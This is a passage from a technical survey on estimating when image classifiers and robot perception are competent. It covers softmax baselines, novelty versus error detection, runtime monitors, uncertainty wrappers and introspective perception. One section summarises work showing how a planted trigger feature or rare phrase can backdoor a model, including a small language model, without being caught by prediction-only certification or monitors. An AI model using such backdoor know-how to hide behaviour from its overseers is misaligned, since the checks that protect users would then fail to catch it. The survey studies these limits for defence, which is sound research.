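ALICE and PaRCE both multiply their two terms, which fixes each term's influence on the result. Later estimators mostly learn from data how much weight to give each signal. *Suitability Filter* (2025) takes several signals from a classifier and fits a logistic regression on held-out, labeled cases to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. The result is a probability of being correct, as the definition of competency requires, but its calibration may not carry over to a new population. It could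 reasonably carry over if the new population is a subgroup of the old one, such as loan applicants with short credit histories. This doesn't apply to an astronaut in a lunar scene if the old population contained only uninhabited scenes.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information in a network's features that is missing from its softmax output. They found that most measures of distance to a class repeat what is in the softmax output, because training arranges the features so that the last layer can separate the classes. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but the benefit was only about 0.2 points when the score was combined with softmax.

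Their estimator, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and works with what is left. It measures the distance from x to its 100th nearest neighbor among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles and combines them as

score = (softmax percentile)^w × (typicality percentile)^(1−w)

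With w = 0.5, this score ranks images exactly as a plain product would. The values of w that worked best on ordinary validation images ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so the score depends mostly on softmax. Suppose an image has a softmax percentile of 0.5 and is less typical of its class than 96 percent of correctly classified images. With w = 0.9, it scores 0.39, while a perfectly typical image with the same softmax percentile scores 0.54. With a plain product, the two scores would be 0.02 and 0.5.

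Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks under 77 kinds of change to the images, including noise, blur, artistic renderings and naturally difficult photographs. It matched or beat softmax in 382 of the 385 combinations, measured by the error rate among accepted answers across all thresholds. The gains were small on three networks, where the average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855, from 0.853 to 0.858 and from 0.832 to 0.841, with the most improvement where softmax was weakest. Mahalanobis distance and Trust Score, when used alone, did worse than softmax on all three, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.42 on one of them, which is worse than guessing.

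These results cast doubt on Mahalanobis distance as a guide to ordinary mistakes, but they don't show that CANARY is better than ALICE or PaRCE, which Shin and Kim did not test. Their tests also concern mistakes among known classes, where an in-distribution term helps least. CANARY can't detect a changed image that looks typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim use the score only for ranking, so it would need calibrating before anyone could read it as a probability.

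Another option is to keep the two terms separate, because their product is the same for a familiar image classified with low confidence (0.99 × 0.6) and a strange one classified with high confidence (0.6 × 0.99). *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores with a threshold for each, and accepts an answer only if it passes both. It measures success by F1, which is high when most accepted answers are right and most known images get a correct, accepted answer. On a classifier with 100 classes, softmax alone reached an F1 of 57.0 out of 100 when the foreign images were very different from the training data, and the best second score raised this to 59.2. When the foreign images were similar to the training data, softmax alone reached 67.4 and no second score added more than 0.3.

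Those figures use the thresholds that worked best on each test set, so adding a second score could not have made them worse. In a fairer trial, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on one kind of foreign image and tested them on another. Softmax alone had an F1 of 24.4, the second score alone had 24.9, and the two together had 26.0. The combination still did better, but it would have reached 31.9 with thresholds suited to the new images.

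Softmax confidence remains hard to beat at detecting ordinary mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that, in careful evaluations, elaborate methods rarely detected a classifier's errors better than softmax and other simple scores. In Li and colleagues' tests, improving the classifier helped more than adding a second score. They trained it on blended and distorted images, among other changes, and the F1 for softmax alone rose from 57.0 to 61.4 on very different foreign images and from 67.4 to 70.7 on similar ones. Part of that gain came from the classifier's accuracy rising from 77.3 to 81.7 percent. Adding the best second score to the improved classifier raised the F1 further on very different images, to 64.8, but barely changed it on similar ones.

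## How competency differs from out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector, or novelty detector, separates familiar (in-distribution) inputs from unfamiliar ones. A competency score should separate right answers from wrong ones. The two are easy to confuse because networks tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. But a network can also be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. For a classifier trained on daytime street scenes, the four cases might look like this:

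| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A pedestrian by day, labeled "pedestrian" | A half-hidden cyclist by day, labeled "pedestrian" |
| Unfamiliar input | A pedestrian at night, labeled "pedestrian" | A mattress, labeled "cone" |

A perfect novelty detector accepts every in-distribution input, including those the model gets wrong, and refuses every out-of-distribution input, including those the model gets right. A system using a perfect competency score would accept all the inputs the model gets right and refuse the rest, whether or not they are in-distribution.

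The difference can be large. The classifier in the earlier calibration example was much less accurate at night. If it was trained only on daytime images, a perfect novelty detector would reject all 100 night images and no others.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (familiar, accepted) | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| Night (unfamiliar, refused) | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

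The detector catches only 46 of the 100 errors, and more than half of its refusals reject correct answers. Its AUROC is 1 for separating familiar from unfamiliar images but 0.70 for separating correct from incorrect answers. The error rate among accepted images falls from 10 to 6 percent. A perfect error detector could have reduced it to zero with the same number of refusals.

### Testing a perfect novelty detector

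Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, ran this comparison on real images. They call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. They paired each of three familiar sets of small images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a novelty detector that was never wrong and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

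With two networks, there were 54 tests in total. In the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall (the share of errors it caught) was below 0.93. Recall was even lower on altered images and adversarial examples. Every refusal of a new class was justified because the network had no right answer to give, but many refusals on the other unfamiliar sets discarded right answers.

The recall of about 0.93 depends on how common the new classes are. Suppose a network errs on 6 percent of familiar images and on every image from a new class. If half of all inputs come from new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 94 percent of the errors. If only 1 percent of inputs come from new classes, the detector catches 14 percent, because most of the errors are then on familiar images. Few systems encounter new classes half the time, so tests with large unfamiliar sets probably overstate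 the detector's recall.

It can also be hard to decide which inputs are unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2 and 37.9 percent. The choice of which step makes the images out-of-distribution is arbitrary. It is much clearer whether the network labeled each image correctly, at least until the images are too bright for people to recognize. Measuring error detection also takes no extra data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers use the same data sets to evaluate out-of-distribution detection and error detection, changing only which cases count as positive.

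Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 tests and found that the rankings for novelty detection and error detection differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but its recall for unfamiliar images did not stand out in the same way.

The distinction also matters when engineers build a monitor. They usually fit it to the whole training set, which often includes images that the network gets wrong, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also points out. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out, which takes almost no extra work, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Its precision, the share of refusals that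 were justified, stayed at about 0.68.

### What each family of detector measures

Pohland and Tomlin sort novelty detectors into four families. Each measures something different, and each misses a different kind of wrong answer.

| Family | What it measures | Wrong answers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based, such as softmax confidence | How strongly the output favors one known class | Confident mistakes, on familiar or unfamiliar inputs |
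| Distance-based, such as Mahalanobis distance | How far the input's features lie from those of the training data | Inputs whose features resemble those of the wrong class |
| Density-based | How common such inputs are under a model of the training data | Mistakes on common-looking inputs |
| Reconstruction-based, such as PaRCE's autoencoder term | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the input | Mistakes on inputs that are easy to rebuild |

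Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these quantities differ too much from unfamiliarity for small improvements to fix the problem. An output-based score, for example, measures doubt about which known class to choose. A photograph that contains two known objects causes such doubt even though it is familiar. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, output-based scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar pictures of striped textures, meanwhile, got scores as confident as those of familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

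Some of these failures matter less for competency. Low confidence is reasonable for a photograph with two objects if only one of the two labels will count as right. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95 percent of the examples from SNLI, an unfamiliar collection. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have been right about many of them. A competency score should not flag the examples the model gets right, even though a novelty detector should.

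Distance-based scores can miss inputs from new classes because training rewards a network only for features that separate the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The score failed at out-of-distribution detection, and it also failed as a measure of competency because the network gives every dog a wrong label.

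Even when the features contain the necessary difference, a distance also includes many irrelevant differences. Keeping only the directions that best distinguished each unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped detect new object classes made textures harder to detect.

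A density-based detector can get worse as its model of the training data gets better. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution centered on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar values exactly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so −2 is ranked as unfamiliar as 2, and the AUROC is about 0.86. Ranking the values from low to high gives 0.92, but a density model would produce that ranking only if its center were so far to the left that it fit the familiar values badly. Good detection depends on how likely an input is under the unfamiliar source compared with the familiar one, and the density model estimates only the likelihood under the familiar source.

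Reconstruction-based detectors miss unfamiliar inputs that are easy to reconstruct, like the 20 km/h sign in Pohland and Tomlin's tests. The reconstruction loss also doesn't depend on the classifier's answer, so it is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Common remedies

Li, Lu and colleagues object to using disagreement among an ensemble's networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network fits the training data best. With unlimited familiar data, that uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would be as common as before. In a three-class test of a related method, detection became worse as the training set grew.

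Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else." Li, Lu and colleagues did this for a network that recognized keyboards and porcupines. The extra class contained pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network then handled bottles and cans well, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Developers can also train a network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad collection of outliers. Doing this improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent. The method makes unfamiliar inputs easier to flag, but the network classifies fewer of them correctly, so it is a poor choice when the aim is more correct answers.

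Larger networks are better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but performance improves slowly with size. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labeled examples of both kinds to find the best separation a network's features would allow. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

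### Comparing detectors by the errors they let through

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested novelty detectors and error detectors with a single measure, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all possible thresholds. Unlike AUROC, this measure also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. One method, ConfidNet, trains an additional network to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. It had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. But Monte Carlo dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower average error rate, 6.7 percent compared with 7.3 percent for ConfidNet.

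The table gives this average error rate, in percent, for softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance. The model is a vision transformer, a modern type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Distorted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes, similar photographs | 23.8 | 21.9 |
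| New classes, more varied photographs | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Mahalanobis distance did better on only two of the three sets of new classes. For those sets, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images the classifier got wrong, so the figures don't count failures to catch ordinary mistakes. Across all their data sets, no published method beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of causes of failure. Novelty detectors had an advantage mainly on new classes very different from the training data. Shin and Kim's 2026 results for Mahalanobis distance on known classes are consistent with this.

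Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. At limited numerical precision, confidences extremely close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on a ten-class dataset, switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. When a new method beats softmax by a few points, the difference may therefore be due only to rounding.

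### When unfamiliarity is a useful warning

These results concern labeled images. An engineer preparing for conditions that nobody has recorded has no such images, and so cannot measure how often the network will be wrong. If errors would have serious consequences, it can make sense to reject unfamiliar inputs anyway. ALICE and PaRCE take a similar precaution by treating the probability of success on an out-of-distribution input as zero.

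Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a refusal carries a penalty of 1. Refusing is then better whenever the chance of error is above 10 percent. In the example with 1,000 images, accepting everything leads to 100 errors, for a total penalty of 1,000. Refusing all 100 night images leaves 54 errors and adds 100 refusals, for a total of 640. The novelty detector is therefore well worth having, even though it discards 54 right answers. If the network had been right about 95 of the night images, refusing them all would have raised the total penalty.

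A test from aviation includes examples of both outcomes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in computer-generated images of a landing approach. Their novelty monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy (a measure of visual variety) is extreme compared with the training images. An error monitor checks whether the network's internal values lie within the range seen for correct detections. A third monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approved approach. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network was wrong 20.2 percent of the time. The rates below are calculated from the published results.

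| Monitor | Errors refused | Good images refused | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The novelty monitor did little better than refusing a fifth of the images at random. The error monitor caught as many errors but refused fewer than half as many good images. Using all three monitors more than doubled the share of errors caught, but the error rate among accepted images was only slightly lower than with the error monitor alone.

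The results changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the error monitor caught only 6 percent. They explain that error monitors depend on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. They recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first, then using the error monitor for the finer decisions.

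However, this precaution can reject many images that the network gets right. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71 percent of images, and the novelty monitor refused 94 percent of those. With a medium level of frosted blur, the monitor did worse than refusing at random, catching 16 percent of the errors and refusing 22 percent of the good images. Dario and colleagues accept a high refusal rate in such conditions because they are rare, but conclude that their monitors refuse too many good images overall for safety-critical use. Their novelty monitor is deliberately simple, and a better one might refuse fewer good images.

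### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use learning theory to study whether any method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a result from 2022. They call a problem learnable if some method, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule. They derive a condition that every learnable case must meet, and prove that in several settings no method can succeed.

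For example, suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs in operation are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar numbers lie between 2 and 3, a rule that accepts everything from 0 to 1 makes no mistakes. If they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that rule accepts all of them and is wrong half the time. Accepting only numbers below 0.5 would wrongly refuse half of the familiar inputs, but it would be wrong only 25 percent of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which rule to use, no matter how many familiar examples they include.

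Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. For instance, house numbers and animals hardly overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the necessary amount of data depend on the sources, which turns several of the negative results positive. This would not solve the example above, where no amount of familiar data is enough. Even a detector with a theoretical guarantee would still accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

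### Two models with identical test results

A separate limit applies to checks made before a model goes into use. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis prove that two models can have identical results on every test of their predictions and still behave very differently after conditions change. Their construction uses an input feature, v, that is zero throughout the test data. It could stand for a sensor channel that is active only under stress, or for a trigger that an attacker has planted. The reliable model gives v no weight. The compromised model is the same except that it gives v a weight of W:

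compromised score(x) = reliable score(x) + W × v(x)

While v is zero, the last term vanishes and the two models give the same output for every input. Suppose W = 8 and v becomes 1 after the change. If the reliable model has a score of −2 for some input, or a probability of 0.12 in a logistic model, the compromised model has a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998, which reverses the prediction. In a simulation with this weight, both models were right on 82.4 percent of the test data. When v became active, the compromised model's accuracy dropped to 40.9 percent.

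Any check that uses only the test inputs, the correct answers and the models' predictions has the same data for both models. It therefore raises an alarm equally often for both and can't distinguish them better than chance. This applies to accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, the share of cases in which a set of candidate answers contains the right one. A version of the result holds if v is nearly constant. When the standard deviation of v was at most 0.1, the coverage of the two models differed by less than 0.005.

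Similarly, a software test cannot find a fault in code that it never runs. Shakhovska and colleagues show only that such a pair of models can exist, not that deployed models usually contain a hidden feature of this kind. The theorem also doesn't cover checks of a model's internal weights, which would reveal W, or monitors that receive inputs after deployment. A novelty detector could easily detect that a feature had stopped being zero. But it would raise the same alarm for both models, because it depends only on the inputs, even though the reliable model still handles those inputs as well as before.

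Examining a model's internals doesn't always expose the problem either. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare phrase in 20 percent of the training messages from one class. Adding the phrase to messages from the other class made the model misclassify 99 percent of them. Coverage on clean messages barely changed, and an analysis of which words influenced the model's answers didn't reveal the phrase because the clean messages didn't contain it.

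Shakhovska and colleagues also report that a gate based on their competence signals cut errors by 28 percent. That figure matches their results for a model that predicts which Reddit posts about climate will get many upvotes. The error rate fell from 32.4 to 23.4 percent, but the gate let through only half of the posts. When it let through 70 percent, the error rate fell by 17 percent, to 26.9 percent. For Telegram messages, the error rate fell from 29.2 to 18.9 percent when the gate let through half.

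The gate clearly ranks errors better than chance, but this doesn't establish that it needs information about explanations. In a separate analysis of how error rates varied with conditions, adding this information to the prediction-based signals raised the share of variation explained from 57 to 67 percent on Reddit, but only from 75 to 76 percent on Telegram. Shakhovska and colleagues also describe a monitor that tracks a model's competence over time without labels, but the values they tabulate for it are just averages of one minus the softmax confidence. On Telegram, the monitor rose from 0.212 in January to 0.247 in March, while the error rate rose from 13.4 to 27.5 percent. By May, the error rate had reached 34.6 percent, but the monitor had fallen to 0.242.

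## Predicting competency from operating conditions

A record of how a driverless car's network performs in darkness and in rain would help an operator decide whether to send the car out on a rainy night, before there are any camera images to score. The record can also explain a low score in terms a person can act on, such as "too dark." To build it, engineers have to find out which conditions affect the network's performance, measure performance in each, and have the system recognize those conditions when they recur.

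### The BAE Systems experiment

Planer and Sierchio tried this with their simulated car. They generated 80,000 images in Gazebo, a robot simulator, under conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night. They used half to train AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to estimate the distance to obstacles. Any obstacle within 8 meters required a maneuver.

They discuss performance in terms of mean squared error, though they expect their conclusions to extend to more complex measures. The choice of measure matters for a car. If the network places an obstacle at 9 meters when it is 7 meters away, the squared error is only 4, but the car fails to turn. Placing an obstacle at 28 meters instead of 25 gives a squared error of 9 and has no consequences.

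A real camera image doesn't come with a label such as "dusk," so the system has to find the conditions itself. Planer and Sierchio used hierarchical Dirichlet processes for this. *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Teh, Jordan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the method with collections of text. The method ignores word order and treats a document's words as drawn from several topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities for words. An article on university funding might draw on "education" and "finance," and one on university football on "education" and "sports." The method infers the topics from the words alone, without the number of topics being set in advance.

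A Dirichlet process leaves the number of groups open by following a rule that statisticians explain with a restaurant. Customers are data points and tables are groups. A new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people there, or starts a new one:

P(table k) = m_k / (n + α)

P(new table) = α / (n + α)

Here n is the number of customers already in the restaurant, m_k is the number at table k, and α is a constant. Suppose α = 1 and nine customers sit at two tables, six at one and three at the other. The tenth joins the larger table with probability 0.6, the smaller with 0.3, and a new table with 0.1. With the same α, 40,000 customers would occupy about 11 tables on average, so the number of groups grows slowly with the data. The rule is only a starting assumption, and the algorithm moves points between tables many times, based on both the rule and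 how well each point fits the others at its table.

Teh and colleagues add a second level, a shared menu of topics that grows by the same kind of rule, because with only a separate restaurant for each document, the "education" topic in one document would have no connection to the same topic in another. Each table serves one topic from the menu, so documents share topics but mix them in different proportions.

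For the car, the documents are images and the words are visual features. An image might be 70 percent "dark" and 30 percent "rain." Planer and Sierchio do not specify the features, but they report that the conditions were much more useful when the method also used measurements of the network's performance to learn the topics. Without these measurements, the method could group images by the color of the buildings, which may have no effect on the errors. The topics start out without names. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) describes an interface in BAE's MindfuL software where users review past data and label the conditions the software has found.

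### Strategies as a sign of competency

Planer and Sierchio also examined how the network arrived at its estimates. For each image, they recorded the network's pattern of activations (its internal values), then grouped similar patterns and called each group a strategy. In their example, the network typically uses strategy 1 in darkness and uses strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 on a dark image, it is probably processing the image inappropriately.

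This check is attractive because it doesn't require the true distance. But a strategy is only a cluster of activation patterns, so a mismatch is a useful warning only if past mismatches coincided with errors. Planer and Sierchio don't report how often they did. The network can also misjudge the distance while using its normal strategy for darkness. The check also requires the network's activations during operation. According to Avionics International, MindfuL needed only the sensor data after training, which is enough to predict a strategy but not to identify the one the network used.

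The operating conditions indicate which strategy the network is likely to use and how well it is likely to perform. The software turns these predictions into statements for the operator. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives the example of a system that has avoided obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 percent accuracy, so the software recommends manual override.

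### The results and what they leave open

Planer and Sierchio define four measures. Their "coverage" refers to operating conditions, not to the share of cases that a gate lets through.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the system identifies the conditions that affect competency | Above 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicts the network's strategy correctly | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution of strategies |
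| Fidelity | How often performance falls within the predicted band | 80% with a few combinations of conditions, 99% with the full set |
| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No figure |

Correctness rises from 90 to 100 percent because predicting how often the network uses each strategy is easier than predicting which strategy it uses on each image. Suppose the network randomly uses strategy 1 on 90 percent of dark images and strategy 3 on the rest. Nobody could correctly predict the strategy for a single image more than 90 percent of the time. A forecast of "90 percent strategy 1, 10 percent strategy 3" would be perfect, but it wouldn't identify the images that get strategy 3.

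Planer and Sierchio calculate fidelity with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower Brier scores are better, so a fidelity of 99 percent presumably means a Brier score of 0.01. If the network succeeded 99 percent of the time, a constant prediction of 0.99 would get the same score while ignoring the operating conditions. Planer and Sierchio don't give the network's success rate, so the 99 percent figure is hard to judge.

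Planer and Sierchio also measured competency on the training data. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on images they have trained on, so these estimates may be too high for new images. The jump in fidelity to 99 percent calls for particular caution, because a detailed set of conditions can fit the quirks of the images used to learn it. They don't say whether they calculated the four measures on separate images.

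Planer and Sierchio give the example of a reliability requirement that the car must detect 99 percent of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny. The system suggests an alternative in "the case where the CNN is likely to fail is greater than 99%." Read literally, this means the system suggests one only when failure is almost certain, so it would do nothing on a dark road where the network misses 40 percent of obstacles. A more sensible reading is that it acts when the chance of success falls below the required 99 percent, or when the chance of failure exceeds 1 percent. Planer and Sierchio also give no reliability figures with and without the suggestions, so their experiment shows that conditions can help predict performance in a simulator, but not that acting on the predictions made the car more reliable.

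### Bounding the failure rate in each condition

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, introduced a method with more explicit statistics. It surrounds an existing model with a component that estimates the probability that the model's answer is wrong. The component considers errors caused by the model's limitations, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope.

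To build a wrapper, engineers first list factors that could affect input quality, such as rain, darkness or distance. They then train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, to separate situations where the model tends to be right from those where it tends to be wrong. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, such as "dark, heavy rain, more than 15 meters away." Finally, they run the model on new data that represent its intended use, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper bound on the model's failure rate there.

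The bound depends on the amount of data as well as the number of errors. If a leaf contains 200 independent cases and no errors, the exact upper bound at 99.9 percent confidence is 3.4 percent. With 1,000 cases and no errors, it is 0.7 percent. A rare condition therefore gets a cautious estimate even if the model has never failed in it.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested wrappers on recordings of German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of impairment to the images, including haze, a steamed-up lens and dirt on the sign, in combinations based on historical weather and real street locations. The network misclassified 7.9 percent of single images. A majority vote over successive images of the same sign reduced the error rate to 3.7 percent by the tenth image.

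The vote makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. In the tests, multiplying the error rates of successive images, as if their errors were independent, gave highly overconfident estimates. Groß and colleagues instead gave the tree information about the history of the vote, such as the share of earlier images that agreed with the current answer. In 65.9 percent of cases, the wrapper could then bound the chance of error at 0.72 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. For single images, the lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases.

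These bounds may be somewhat too low. The calibration images came from 392 recordings, each altered in 28 ways, and Groß and colleagues point out that errors within a series are strongly dependent. A thousand images from a few dozen recordings provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated images, so the real confidence may be below 99.9 percent.

Decision trees also create abrupt boundaries. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 meters, which can move the case to a leaf with a very different failure rate. The study tested five smoother models on simulated pedestrian detection. The best, a random forest (the average of many trees), had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree, 0.119 compared with 0.122. But all five tended to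 underestimate the failure rate, which the single tree hardly ever did, and for a safety estimate, underestimation is probably a bigger problem than an abrupt boundary.

A wrapper works for any model whose errors depend on measurable factors. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied wrappers to networks that identify cell types in blood samples, and used them to calculate upper and lower bounds on cell counts. Suppose a network labels 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with a 2 percent chance of error, and labels 500 others as not lymphocytes, each with a 1 percent chance of error. The number of lymphocytes is then between 980 and 1,005. Doctors use such counts to look for immune disorders, but all 100 blood donors in the study were healthy, so the error rates could be different in patients who have these disorders.

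*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), also from the Fraunhofer group, compares wrappers with conformal prediction, whose guarantee covers a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers. Combining the two methods produced the sets that adapted best to the individual case.

### Learning from a robot's past errors

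Wrappers require engineers to list the relevant factors. Introspective perception avoids this by training a second model to predict, from the raw images, where a robot's vision will fail. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Introspective Perception* for a drone that navigated a forest with a single forward-facing camera. To collect examples of failure, they also recorded depth with a pair of cameras and treated it as the ground truth. For each image, they calculated the share of possible flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly classified as safe or blocked. They then trained a network to predict failures from the image and the motion between frames.

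When the predicted failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways or up and down for three seconds to get a better view. With this addition, it flew more than 1,000 meters on average before a pilot had to prevent a crash. Some of the benefit came from the maneuvers, which Daftry and colleagues designed by hand for a few known problems, such as overexposure and sudden rotation. The second model also did better than the depth system's own uncertainty estimate when they used each to discard unreliable images.

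*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) made the predictions more specific. Its ground robot detected obstacles with two cameras, and a depth sensor checked the results during training. From about 6 million image patches, a network learned to predict whether each patch would lead to a false obstacle, a missed obstacle or a correct result. The network's average accuracy was about 90 percent, and rose above 96 percent when it left out the 30 percent of patches it was least certain about. The trained network can be copied to other robots, so only one robot needs the expensive depth sensor.

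Rabiee and Biswas then grouped the patches that the network had flagged as likely failures. One group showed reflections and glare, and the other showed dark edges at the bottoms of walls. Nobody had given the system these categories, so the method can find causes of failure that an engineer's list might omit. However, Rabiee and Biswas chose to look for two groups after inspecting a plot of the data, so these groups may contain rarer causes.

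A faulty distance estimate doesn't always stop a robot from reaching its destination. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich et al., 2021) therefore adds a model that uses the flagged patches to predict navigation failures, such as collisions or getting stuck. The robot keeps a failure probability for each stretch of its map and updates it after every pass. If this probability starts at 1 percent and the model predicts a 70 percent chance of failure, the new estimate is 70 percent. A second pass with the same prediction raises it to 99.8 percent, because the update treats each pass as independent evidence. This estimate is too high if the same patch of glare caused both predictions.

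They compared this planner with one that avoids a stretch only after failures there.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The differences on the real robot were only three and four tasks, so the simulation is the stronger evidence. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images, without first learning which image patches cause perception errors. This network did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one. Failures are rare and hard to collect, and learning about the patches first apparently makes better use of them.

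### Showing what lowered a score

The methods described so far relate failures to conditions before or during operation. Pohland and Tomlin instead start from an image's low PaRCE score and look for its cause by comparing the image with similar images that score high, called counterfactuals. If the main difference is that the counterfactual is darker, the original was probably too bright.

*Measuring the Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Using It to Enforce Reliability* tests two quick methods besides the searches described earlier. The first uses the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image, which tends to remove an astronaut or correct the brightness. This gave a high-scoring image for 89 percent of the lunar images and 75 percent of the speed signs. The second finds the familiar image with the closest autoencoder code and reconstructs that instead, which succeeded for 99.5 percent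 of the lunar images and 91 percent of the speed signs. Both methods took less than 20 milliseconds, compared with one to four seconds for a search among the codes.

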